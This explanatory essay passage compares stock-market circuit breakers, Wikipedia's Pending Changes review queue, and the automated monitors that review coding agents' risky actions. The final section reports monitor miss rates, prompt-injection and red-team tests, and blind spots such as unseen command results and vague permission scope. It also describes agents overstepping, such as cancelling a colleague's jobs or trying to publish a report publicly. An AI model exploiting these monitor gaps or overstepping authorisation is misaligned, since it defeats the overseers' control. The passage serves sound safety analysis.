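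On 27 October 1997, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped for 30 minutes at 2:36 p.m. After trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points within 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff later noted that the index had fallen at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little sign of a shortage of buyers that would justify a halt. In 1998 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. The Flash Crash did not trigger a halt because the 9% fall was below the lowest threshold.

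The current rules date from 2012 and depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, has fallen from its previous close. A fall of 7% stops all trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. All of the more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading as planned, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the futures exchange in Chicago, where people trade contracts on the S&P 500, stopped about a minute later than the stock exchanges because its staff halted trading by hand. Traders bought and sold about 4,400 contracts in those gaps. Kodres notes in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that stopping one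 market leads traders to move to a connected one, which is why the two have to stop together.

S&P 500 futures now resume trading ten minutes into a 7% or 13% halt, five minutes before stocks can. This gives stock traders a fresh market price to consult before the reopening auctions without lengthening the halt.

### Whether an expected halt brings on the fall

Traders who see the market down 6% know that trading will halt for a while at 7%. Some may decide to sell immediately, and their sales push the market towards 7%. Economists call this the magnet effect, and if it is strong, a circuit breaker helps cause the falls it is meant to interrupt.

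Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a mathematical model of the effect, built by the MIT economist Chen and three co-authors. They compared the same simulated market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors cannot sell during a halt, whatever news arrives. Some are unwilling to take that risk and sell beforehand, and the price falls until others are willing to hold the shares through the halt. In the model, this lowers prices in general, makes them more volatile near the threshold, and makes the probability of a halt rise faster and faster as the market approaches it.

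The team then examined trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, prices became more volatile, large downward moves became more likely and trading volume rose. This matches the model. However, the market gets close to a threshold only when something has already gone badly wrong, and prices would be volatile on such days anyway. Unlike the model, the real data can't show how the same days would have gone without a circuit breaker.

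China's circuit breaker provides a closer comparison because it lasted four trading days. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January the index reached the first threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33 p.m., about six minutes after trading had resumed. On 7 January it reached the first at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58 a.m., after only about a minute of trading between the halts. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

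Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for sudden moves in futures prices too large for ordinary volatility to explain. They compared those four days with the ten trading days before them. Jumps occurred in 13 of 2,700 minutes (0.48%) before the rule and in 10 of 624 minutes (1.60%) under it, and the jumps under the rule were on average more than twice as large. Under the rule, jumps also became more likely as the index fell towards the threshold. The team found no such pattern in an earlier period when the index fell just as far but no circuit breaker existed. Near the threshold, traders became more eager to trade immediately, while the number of shares on offer hardly changed.

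The same study also gives reason to doubt the magnet effect. Near the threshold, neither the chance of a price fall in a given minute nor ordinary volatility rose, and most earlier research had used these two measures to look for the effect. The evidence for the effect consists of ten jumps in four days.

Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, reached a firmer result from more than 30 million observations of trading in individual Chinese shares. They found that prices tended to fall further as the market neared a threshold, and that the effect was larger for the halt that closed the market for the day than for the 15-minute one. All the observations come from four halts on two days, so the effective sample is much smaller than 30 million. But the difference between the two halts makes sense, because a trader has more reason to rush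 when trading won't resume until the next morning.

### The evidence from March 2020

The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, studied the four US trading halts of March 2020 and found no panic before them. According to the study's summary on John Lothian News, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, whereas traders rushing to get out would have traded more aggressively. ASX's *An Australian perspective on circuit breakers and market quality* adds that the study linked the halts to higher stock returns and lower trading costs. Both the federation, whose members run circuit breakers, and ASX, which operates the Australian stock exchange, have an interest in these findings.

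The MWCB Working Group also rejected the idea of a magnet effect at the 7% and 13% thresholds. It argued that the S&P 500 had not been drawn to either threshold, because it kept falling after each halt and was down between 8.0% and 12.2% at the day's low. On 11 March the index fell 6.07%, less than the 7% needed to trigger a halt.

The lows are weaker evidence than they appear, because they can reflect later news. On 16 March the market recovered after the halt, then fell in the last 35 minutes of trading after President Trump said that the virus might not be under control until July or August. A rebound straight after a halt is better evidence of a rush before it, though it could also mean that the halt had calmed people down. On 9 March the index recovered to 5.5% below the previous close, and after the first three halts, more stocks paused for rising too fast than for falling too fast.

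Traders also had little time to rush to trade before three of the four halts, which came within six minutes of the opening. On 16 March the index was down 7% one second after trading began. The exception was 18 March, when the market slid towards the threshold over a couple of hours. Kodres judged that prices in March 2020 fell faster as the decline neared 7% and took this as a sign of the magnet effect. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning and thought it might have managed without the halts.

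*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* examines trading after a halt. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over the same period. Immediately after reopening, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume also rose, and people bought more of the stocks that had fallen most.

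The magnet effect is most plausible when a halt is long and prices are already close to its threshold. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and the second closed the market. The US thresholds of 1997 had a similar flaw. The evidence that a 15-minute halt at 7% causes a rush to sell is much weaker, and nobody has observed how traders behave near the 20% threshold that would close the US market for the day.

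### South Korea's halts in 2026

Chen recommends setting thresholds according to how volatile a market normally is, and looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. South Korea's trading halts in 2026 show why a fixed threshold can become a problem. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, falls 8% below its previous close. By 26 June this had happened five times that year, compared with six times in all earlier years, according to Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026). Trading stopped again on two consecutive days in July. A halt at 9:03 a.m. on 6 November brought the year's total to at least ten, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

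The fall eased after the 9 March halt, and by 2:30 p.m. the index was down 6.49%, according to The Financial News (2026). But on 23 June selling continued after the market reopened, and the index fell by nearly 10%, according to DSIJ's *KOSPI Trading Halted for 20 Minutes*. Neither day shows what would have happened without a halt. Still, the Korean exchange now has more recent halts to study than the US exchanges have had since 1988, and could use them to test whether 8% is still the right threshold.

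## Wikipedia: edits hidden until a reviewer accepts them

A held Wikipedia edit stays hidden from most readers until a volunteer accepts or removes it, which can take minutes or weeks. The hold has no time limit, unlike a trading halt, which usually ends after a set number of minutes whether or not anyone has worked out why the price moved.

### Flagged Revisions and Pending Changes

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, even without an account, and their changes normally appear at once. Other editors can undo vandalism because Wikipedia keeps every earlier version, but readers may see it first. To prevent this, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and its German chapter developed software called Flagged Revisions. The German edition introduced it in May 2008.

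*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual set-up, in which edits by trusted users appear immediately and edits by people with new accounts or no account go into a queue. Account holders become trusted automatically once they have contributed enough, which on German Wikipedia means at least 300 edits and 30 comments, but people without accounts never become trusted. A volunteer with review rights can accept a waiting edit, undo it, or correct it and publish the result.

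Until a reviewer accepts an edit, readers who are not logged in see the last accepted version, while logged-in users see the newest one, according to *Sighted revisions introduced on the German Wikipedia* (2008), an article in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper.

English Wikipedia uses a lighter form, called Pending Changes, only on selected articles. Administrators turn it on for articles with repeated vandalism, copyright violations or improper claims about living people. The main alternative is semi-protection, which stops new and unregistered users from editing the article at all, so Pending Changes restricts these users less. On German Wikipedia, the hold restricted them more, because it replaced immediate publication.

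### Three edits to one article

Suppose that a violinist's biography is under Pending Changes and has no edits waiting.

1. At 9:00 someone without an account adds an unsourced claim that the violinist was convicted of fraud. The software saves the edit and marks it as pending. Readers who are not logged in still see the old article.
2. At 10:00 a new user corrects the violinist's year of birth. The editing page always opens the newest version, so this correction sits on top of the fraud claim. It must wait too.
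3. At 11:00 an experienced editor who is not a reviewer adds a recent prize. Normally the prize would appear at once, but the version underneath contains unreviewed text, so this edit also becomes pending.
4. At noon a reviewer opens the article. The software compares the last accepted version with the newest one and shows all three changes together. Accepting the newest version would publish all of them, including the fraud claim.
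5. The reviewer opens the page history and undoes only the first edit. This creates a fourth version, with the correct year and the prize but without the fraud claim, and the reviewer accepts it.

The last step fails if the prize is on the same line as the fraud claim, because the software cannot undo the first edit separately. Wikipedia's guideline on reviewing pending changes offers two solutions. The reviewer can undo every edit to that line, which removes the prize until someone adds it again, or accept the first edit and then delete the claim by hand, in which case the public may briefly see it.

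An editor can also end the hold by restoring the last accepted version. The software accepts the restored version automatically and does not alert reviewers, according to Wikipedia's information page on pending changes. This would remove the correct year and the prize along with the fraud claim, perhaps before any reviewer had looked at them.

The correction to the year did not depend on the fraud claim, so Errico's rules for AI agents would let an action like it go ahead. But Flagged Revisions publishes whole versions of an article, so every later edit has to wait for the earlier ones. An agent that keeps working while one of its actions is on hold can build up a similar queue of actions waiting behind it.

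### The effects in 17 language editions

Tran and colleagues tested whether Flagged Revisions keeps bad edits from readers and whether it drives contributors away. Of the 24 Wikipedia editions that had adopted it, they studied the 17 with enough activity and usable records. They compared the 12 months before each edition switched it on with the 12 months after, looking for a sudden change in the level or trend of edits. The study had no control group, but the editions switched at different times, so a single outside event is unlikely to explain a change seen across them.

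The researchers counted an edit as bad if someone later reverted it. They expressed each change as a number of standard deviations of that edition's monthly figures, so that small editions counted as much as large ones.

Bad edits visible to the public fell by 1.78 standard deviations among people without accounts and by 1.76 among first-time account holders. Returning account holders showed no clear change, and most of their edits probably did not have to wait. Part of the decrease is automatic because the software hides untrusted edits until someone reviews them. But an edit still counted as visible if a reviewer accepted it and someone later reverted it, so reviewers must have caught many bad edits before publication. The study cannot measure the false positive rate because it also counts good edits that reviewers wrongly reverted as bad.

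Tran and colleagues had also expected people to make better edits once they knew someone would check them, but the share of edits that others reverted hardly changed in any group. This may be because Flagged Revisions does not notify editors when a reviewer accepts or rejects their work, so they get little feedback to learn from.

The feared loss of contributors was mostly small. When the system started, edits by people without accounts dropped by 0.63 standard deviations, while first-time account holders made about as many edits as before. The paper treats the drop as failing its stricter test, which allows for the number of comparisons. But the reported p-value of 0.003 is below the paper's cut-off of 0.00625, so the drop is better supported than the paper suggests.

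The researchers examined nearly two million newcomers who made their first edit in the 90 days before or after the switch, and counted them as returning if they began another editing session within 60 days. Before the switch, about 67% of account holders whose first edits never became public returned, and the researchers estimate that the system reduced this by 2%. Newcomers' return was much more closely linked to whether their first edit was ever published than to the switch.

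These averages combine very different waits. When the study appeared, edits by people without accounts waited a median of two hours on German Wikipedia, which had 19,994 reviewers, and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia, which had 2,422. A newcomer may hardly notice a two-hour wait but give up during a two-week one, and the study does not estimate the effects of short and long waits separately. It also covers only the first year, when a backlog may not yet have built up. Its results are therefore much less reassuring about long holds than about short ones.

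### How long edits wait

The table combines German Wikipedia's *Page review statistics* from 29 June 2024 with English Wikipedia's guideline and information page. The English counts of reviewers and waiting articles are from 19 February 2026, and the description of waits is from February 2025.

| | German Wikipedia | English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Articles covered | Nearly all of 2.9 million | Relatively few, mostly with repeated vandalism |
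| People who can accept edits | 22,025 | 9,023, including 822 administrators |
| Articles with edits waiting | 7,579 | 0 |
| Usual wait | Median of 29 minutes for people without accounts | Rarely more than one or two days |

The German mean wait is almost 27 hours, far above the median, because a minority of edits wait a very long time. One in 20 takes longer than three and a half days. Among articles with edits still waiting, the oldest edit has waited nearly 13 days on average. That average is so high because edits that are reviewed quickly soon drop out of it. The exact numbers may be unreliable, since a bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' issue tracker, described the data on the Hungarian edition's equivalent statistics page as completely wrong.

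Most edits in English Wikipedia's review backlog are good, according to Wikipedia's deferred changes proposal, a plan for a more selective hold. Reviewers deal with vandalism quickly because a page of insults takes seconds to reject. A new, unsourced population figure takes some research, and the guideline lets a reviewer leave a doubtful case for someone else. A slow queue therefore mostly delays people who made good edits.

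Waiting adds almost no information about the edit. By contrast, greylisting shows whether the sender retries, and a trading pause lets other traders respond to the price. The fraud claim about the violinist is no easier to judge after two weeks than after two minutes, unless another editor happens to investigate it. The length of the wait depends almost entirely on how much time reviewers have, and the queue grows if edits arrive faster than reviewers can handle them.

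Waiting can also make the reviewer's job harder. As more people edit the article, the reviewer has to search through several people's work instead of quickly checking one sentence. Edits can go out of date while they wait, for example if one gives a film's ticket sales and the total has since risen. Meanwhile, readers see the old article, which is a problem if the waiting edit removes a false accusation.

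### Keeping the queue short

English Wikipedia keeps its queue short mainly by limiting what enters it. Administrators should not use Pending Changes before a problem has occurred, or on articles that people edit very often, where waiting edits would pile up. Semi-protection is the recommended alternative for those articles.

The review is also brief. Reviewers look for vandalism, copyright violations, legal threats, personal attacks and improper claims about living people. They don't have to confirm that an edit is correct. Wikipedia's essay on pending changes caveats explains that reviewers often aren't experts on the subject, and that judging the content would draw them into disputes on every article they touched. A plausible but false date can therefore pass review, and the article's regular editors have to catch it later.

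German Wikipedia holds edits to almost every article for review, so it needs many more reviewers, and it publishes experienced editors' changes without review. Finnish Wikipedia relies partly on a bot that reviews edits automatically. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Outreachy 31*, a project to rewrite the bot, lists rules for approving an edit, such as when it restores a version that a reviewer has already accepted. Other rules leave an edit for human review, for example if it changes a featured article or if a model rates it as likely to need reverting. One older rule approved edits whose changed words all appeared in the article already, so on its own it would approve an edit that swapped the winner and loser of a football match.

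The deferred changes proposal would hold only edits that a program found suspicious. ClueBot NG, an anti-vandalism bot, estimates the probability that an edit is vandalism and reverts the edit if its score is above a threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate. Under the proposal, the bot could hold edits that score slightly lower, down to the threshold for a 0.15% rate. It would leave edits between that threshold and the one for 0.2% visible but mark them for review. This is the two-threshold method described earlier for AI monitors. Editors approved the plan in 2016, but nobody has built it, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement deferred changes on the English Wikipedia* still lists the task as open.

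Another request on Wikimedia Phabricator would publish newcomers' edits automatically after about two hours unless a reviewer acted first. This would prevent a backlog, because edits that no one reviewed in time would be approved by default. But on German Wikipedia, a quarter of the edits by people without accounts wait longer than two hours and nine minutes. At that pace, more than a quarter of them would go live without review, including any vandalism that reviewers didn't catch within two hours.

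### How English Wikipedia settled the argument

In March 2009 editors voted four to one for a trial of Pending Changes, which began in June 2010 and was meant to last two months. In a poll afterwards, 407 were in favour of adopting the tool and 217 were against. The tool stayed on after the trial period ended.

*The pending changes fiasco* (Beeblebrox, 2011) describes the dispute that followed. Its author, an administrator who had kept using the tool, opened a discussion in February 2011 about whether to keep it permanently. Other editors wanted it turned off before they would discuss its future. One of them, Guy Macon, wrote in reply to the essay that the community had agreed to a fixed end date and that ignoring it had betrayed people's trust. The discussion closed after 101 days. Editors removed the tool from all articles but did not decide whether it could return.

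Another commenter, Rich Farmbrough, thought the trial proposal could have avoided the whole dispute by stating whether the tool would stay on or be turned off while editors discussed its future. Nobody had set a default outcome for when the trial expired, and the edits it held had no expiry default either.

When the question returned in 2012, *The future of pending changes* (Whenaxis, 2012) reported the main arguments. SoWhy objected that the tool let a small group decide whether other people's edits were valid. Xavexgoem liked the idea but feared a huge backlog and thought rejections would discourage newcomers. Dcheagle supported the tool because it let people make good edits while stopping bad ones.

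This time 308 editors supported the tool under a draft policy, 178 opposed it, and 17 wanted to keep it but rejected the policy, according to Eissfeldt and Tony1 (2012), in *Wikimedia Foundation endorses open-access petition to the White House*. The supporters included 193 editors who already had review rights and would do the work. German Wikipedia had adopted its broader system in 2008 with a smaller majority, 638 of 1,189 votes.

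Pending Changes came back on 1 December 2012, and editors have since refused to expand it. In 2016 they rejected proposals to apply it to all articles or to all biographies of living people. In 2017 they dropped a stricter level that would have held edits by everyone except reviewers.

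## Coding agents whose risky actions go to an automated reviewer

A Wikipedia edit may wait days for a reviewer, but a coding agent can't wait that long, because it may need dozens or hundreds of approvals in a day. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each gave these decisions to a second model, which answers much faster than a person. Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*) and has since made it the default. OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for its agent Codex (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

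In both products, a doubtful action waits only while the second model reviews it. The model then approves or refuses the action, and after a refusal the agent looks for another way to do the task. The user usually has to make a decision only when the agent finds no other way or has had several actions refused.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code checks each proposed action in a fixed series of steps and stops at the first step that decides the outcome. The order below comes from both Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, and its earlier account of how it built auto mode.

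1. The user's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule makes Claude Code put the question to the user.
2. Claude Code then allows actions on a built-in list that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files. It also allows most edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers can review and reverse those edits with version control.
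3. Everything else goes to the monitor. This includes shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests and edits outside the project. The monitor starts with a fast check, in which it produces a single token that means either "block" or "allow". Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the fast check flags the action, the monitor reads the same material again, reasons about it step by step and gives a final verdict.
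5. If the verdict is to block, the action does not run. The agent receives a reason, often just the name of the rule it broke, and carries on with the task.

Anthropic based the false positive rates given earlier on 10,000 real actions by its own employees. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the fast check flags about 850 (8.5%), which then have to wait for the slower, reasoned check. That check clears about 810 of them and blocks the other 40 (0.4% of the total).

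The reasoned check also clears some actions that it should stop. Among the 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, the check raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% by letting through about five actions that the fast check had caught. These rates imply that it clears about 95% of the harmless actions that reach it and 11% of the harmful ones. It distinguishes the two well, but the 11% figure rests on very few cases.

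Anthropic also tested 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company. The fast check missed 1.8% of them, and the miss rate rose to 5.7% after the second check. These attempts were probably easier to recognise, since sending passwords to an unknown address looks wrong whatever the user asked for. Deleting a branch is harder to judge because users often want it done.

### What auto mode's monitor reads

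In Anthropic's original design, the monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a dangerous action is safe. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier commands, because an attacker can plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. A separate program scans incoming text for such instructions and warns the agent.

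The monitor did worse on the overreaching actions when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the command results to its input. When given only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed fewer harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

But the missing results can matter a great deal. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel their old computing jobs. The agent lists the jobs, then issues a command to cancel one by its number. The list shows that the job belongs to a colleague, but the monitor sees only the number. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* tested this with nine models and a monitoring procedure modelled on a third product, Qwen Code. Even when the request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, the monitors missed 60% of the wrongful cancellations. When the monitors also saw the command results,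 they missed 4%.

Anthropic has since found ways to give the monitor some facts without passing on whole results. For example, before a destructive command runs, Claude Code can check for unsaved work itself, instead of relying on the agent's account, and send the answer to the monitor.

### When a user's permission lifts a block

Anthropic's configuration guide divides the monitor's blocking rules into hard and soft ones. Users cannot lift a hard block, such as the built-in one on sending private data out, from within the conversation. They can lift a soft block by directly and specifically describing the action. "Force-push this branch" (overwrite its history on the server) is specific enough, but "clean up the repo" is not.

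In the earlier example of the old branches, the monitor would refuse the deletion, and the agent might then ask the user about it. The user could name the branches on the server that they want deleted, and the agent could try again. This is close to a deferral, but the agent decides whether to ask, and Anthropic notes that auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

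Some refusals lead the agent to supply missing information without involving the user. For example, if a command would delete a folder specified by a variable, and the monitor cannot determine which folder that is, it blocks the command. The agent can then resubmit the command with the folder's full path, so the monitor can assess the deletion properly. Here a refusal with a reason serves the same purpose as a hold, because the agent can supply the information by itself within moments.

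Permission normally covers one action. A user who wants to allow a recurring action has to say so or write a rule. A prohibition such as "don't push" stays in force until the user withdraws it. But the monitor finds the prohibition by rereading the conversation each time, and in a long session Claude Code may shorten the conversation to save space and drop the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

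### How Auto-review works

Codex decides what to review mainly by where an action would take effect. By default, the agent works inside a sandbox where it can read files, edit chosen folders and run local commands, but cannot use the network. The sandbox limits what an action can reach but does not discard its effects afterwards, so edits to project files persist.

The agent has to request approval to do anything beyond those limits. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes a separate Codex agent that can answer these requests in place of the user. This reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant commands and their results, and the exact action proposed. It rarely looks up further facts, but it can if doing so changes nothing. Unlike auto mode's monitor, it would often have the list showing who owned the computing job.

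Trębacz and colleagues say a separate agent reviews actions because OpenAI trains the main agent to finish tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

They illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
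| Went to the reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| Reviewer denied them and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer denied them and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions outside the sandbox, whereas Auto-review did so for three. The proportions depend on the work and on how an organisation sets up the sandbox, and the snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

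Trębacz and colleagues used artificial test cases to measure recall, the share of harmful cases that the reviewer denied. Recall was 90.3% for overeager actions and 99.3% for three kinds of prompt injection, including attempts to steal secrets. When they added other kinds, such as destructive deletions, recall for prompt injection fell to 90.2%, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious enough to block. Recall was 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a test that gives credit if the reviewer would deny at least one action in a run.

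The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of real actions that users had approved. If the users were always right, its false positive rate on reviewed actions would be 0.9%. But people often approve requests without much thought, so some of the reviewer's denials may have been correct.

OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate comes from artificial actions and Anthropic's 17% from actions in real sessions, so the difference doesn't show that Auto-review misses less.

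### Why refuse instead of waiting for a person

Both products use more computation to handle most uncertain actions. Claude Code's auto mode runs a reasoned check on a flagged action, and Codex sends a request to a second agent. In both cases, the action is held briefly while a machine reviews it. If the action is still uncertain after that, both products refuse it and the agent continues working. Developers can configure Claude Code to defer particular actions instead, but auto mode doesn't normally do this when it blocks an action.

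The main advantage is that no queue of held actions builds up, and an agent can work through the night without anyone to answer its questions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes an agent at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three sets of proposed code changes ready in the morning. If it had stopped at 11 p.m. to wait for an approval, it would have lost most of those working hours.

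Refusing an action also limits the harm from false positives. A wrongly blocked agent usually has to make one more attempt, according to Anthropic, whereas ending the session would ruin a long task. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials. At Gusto, a company that makes software for small businesses, about 10% of session records from mid-May 2026 onwards contained at least one auto mode denial. If each denied action had waited for a person instead, those sessions would have stalled.

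Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, built a prototype that came closer to a true hold. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack. If OpenAI had sent a tenth of the 720 actions in its snapshot to human reviewers, they would have had 72 questions to answer instead of three. Zhou dropped the prototype when auto mode came out.

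### What a refusal loses

A refusal can leave the user with something other than what they asked for. Suppose the user wanted the old branches removed from the server. The monitor blocks the deletion, and the agent removes the branches on the user's machine instead. That is safer but wrong, and the user may not notice for some time. With a true hold, the user would have answered one question and the agent would have deleted the branches on the server.

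When an action fails or is refused, the alternative an agent tries next is not always safer. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The monitor blocked this and asked the user what to do. The upload had failed for a technical reason, but an agent trying to get around a refusal could make the same kind of choice. The monitor therefore has to check the alternative as carefully as the original action.

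Users of both products can reverse a denial. Claude Code lists recent denials, and the user can mark an action for another attempt. This works much like a deferral that becomes a refusal if nobody answers before it expires, except that the agent has continued working in the meantime. By the time the user approves the deletion, the branches may have changed. OpenAI reduces this risk by limiting an override to one retry of the exact action in the same context. The reviewer checks the retry too and can still deny it.

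A denial can be harder to reverse when it results from a missing verdict. If a separate safety check refuses to process auto mode's request, or the monitor's answer is unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action but leaves it off the list of recent denials, so the user has to find it in the conversation record. When a review times out, Codex tells its agent about the timeout and says that this alone does not prove the action unsafe.

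The most serious loss concerns permission, because more reasoning cannot make a vague request clearer. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* tested two products' monitors on routine tasks with loosely worded requests. Auto mode's monitor approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). Auto-review approved 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions (93%) and blocked 12 of 116 authorised ones (10%), so it blocked a slightly smaller share of out-of-scope actions (7%) than of authorised ones. The difference in block rates was not statistically significant for either product, so in this test neither monitor could reliably tell out-of-scope actions from authorised ones.

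These miss rates are far above the companies' own, mainly because the tests cover different kinds of actions. OpenAI's overeager cases involve data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, which look dangerous in themselves. In the independent test, an action might be wrong only because the files belonged to a colleague. Across the three products tested, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any command result, so no monitor could have known about them. The independent test also used deliberately ambiguous tasks, so its rates exaggerate how often this happens in ordinary work.

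When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests and ran the tasks again, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. So one well-chosen question at the start of a task could prevent more mistakes than a monitor that checks every step. The study did not measure how often an agent would have to ask, and a real user might give an incomplete answer.

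Auto-review sometimes approved actions even after recognising that the user had not authorised them. The reviewer rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the rules stated, it gave a low authorisation rating to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. Asking the user about these 16 would have been a good option, because the reviewer had already identified that authorisation was missing and the user could have supplied it in a sentence.

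### Leaving the choice to fixed rules

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises that fixed rules, rather than a language model, should ultimately determine which actions wait for a person, because a model that reads untrusted text might be misled into calling a dangerous request low-risk. In the suggested scheme, an agent can read without approval, small changes need one reviewer, and higher-risk actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to someone else or the system blocks the action.

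Under these rules, a person would have to review the deletion of the branches, however confident a monitor was. This protects the colleague's work but causes many more interruptions, because even a minor change needs a reviewer. AWS itself warns that people who have to review everything start to approve without thinking.

Fixed rules and automated review can be combined. Auto mode and Auto-review already use fixed rules to decide which actions skip review. Users of auto mode can add an ask rule for, say, every push to the server, and leave other decisions to the monitor. According to Vorwerck, Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A rule for sending email is easy to write, but a rule that separates harmless deletions from harmful ones would be much harder, because the difference depends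 on who owns the files and what the user meant.

### Does automated review reduce harm?

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts whose owners had agreed to such analysis. A model rated each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity Anthropic examined.

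Users chose which mode to work in, which could explain part of the gap. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when working on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, sessions with manual approval will include more of the work in which a serious accident is possible. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm across all use. The comparison is still consistent with Anthropic's controlled study, in which 1,053 paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did.

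Two outside firms have tested the monitors against attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the results to improve auto mode, mostly by giving the monitor more information about the environment it protects. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed. It also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

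Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test prompt injection, made 720 attempts against each model. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with no permission checks, so the monitor had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The test is more informative about OpenAI's Auto-review, which reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which could change the result.

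Both companies warn against relying on these systems alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who now carefully approves every action. Trębacz and colleagues found that testers could sometimes mislead Auto-review into approving commands. They add that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, a problem studied in AI control research. Auto-review also never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

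OpenAI (2026) describes a further check in its internal use of Codex. When security software reports unusual activity, another AI agent compares the activity with the user's request and the record of approvals, then sends its analysis to the security team. This can catch a mistaken approval, but only after the action has taken effect.

### Users who loosen the checks or switch them off

People who tire of approving actions can turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Some of these rules were narrow, but 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with allow rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.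 In addition, as mentioned earlier, a quarter of interactive sessions skipped permission checks altogether.

OpenAI found the same habits among its own users. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". Others switched to full access, which removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

The strongest argument for automated review is that users are more likely to leave a monitor on if it rarely interrupts them, and one that misses 17% of overreaching actions is still much better than none. Anthropic collected its figures before it made auto mode the default in August, so we cannot tell from them whether people then stopped bypassing the checks.

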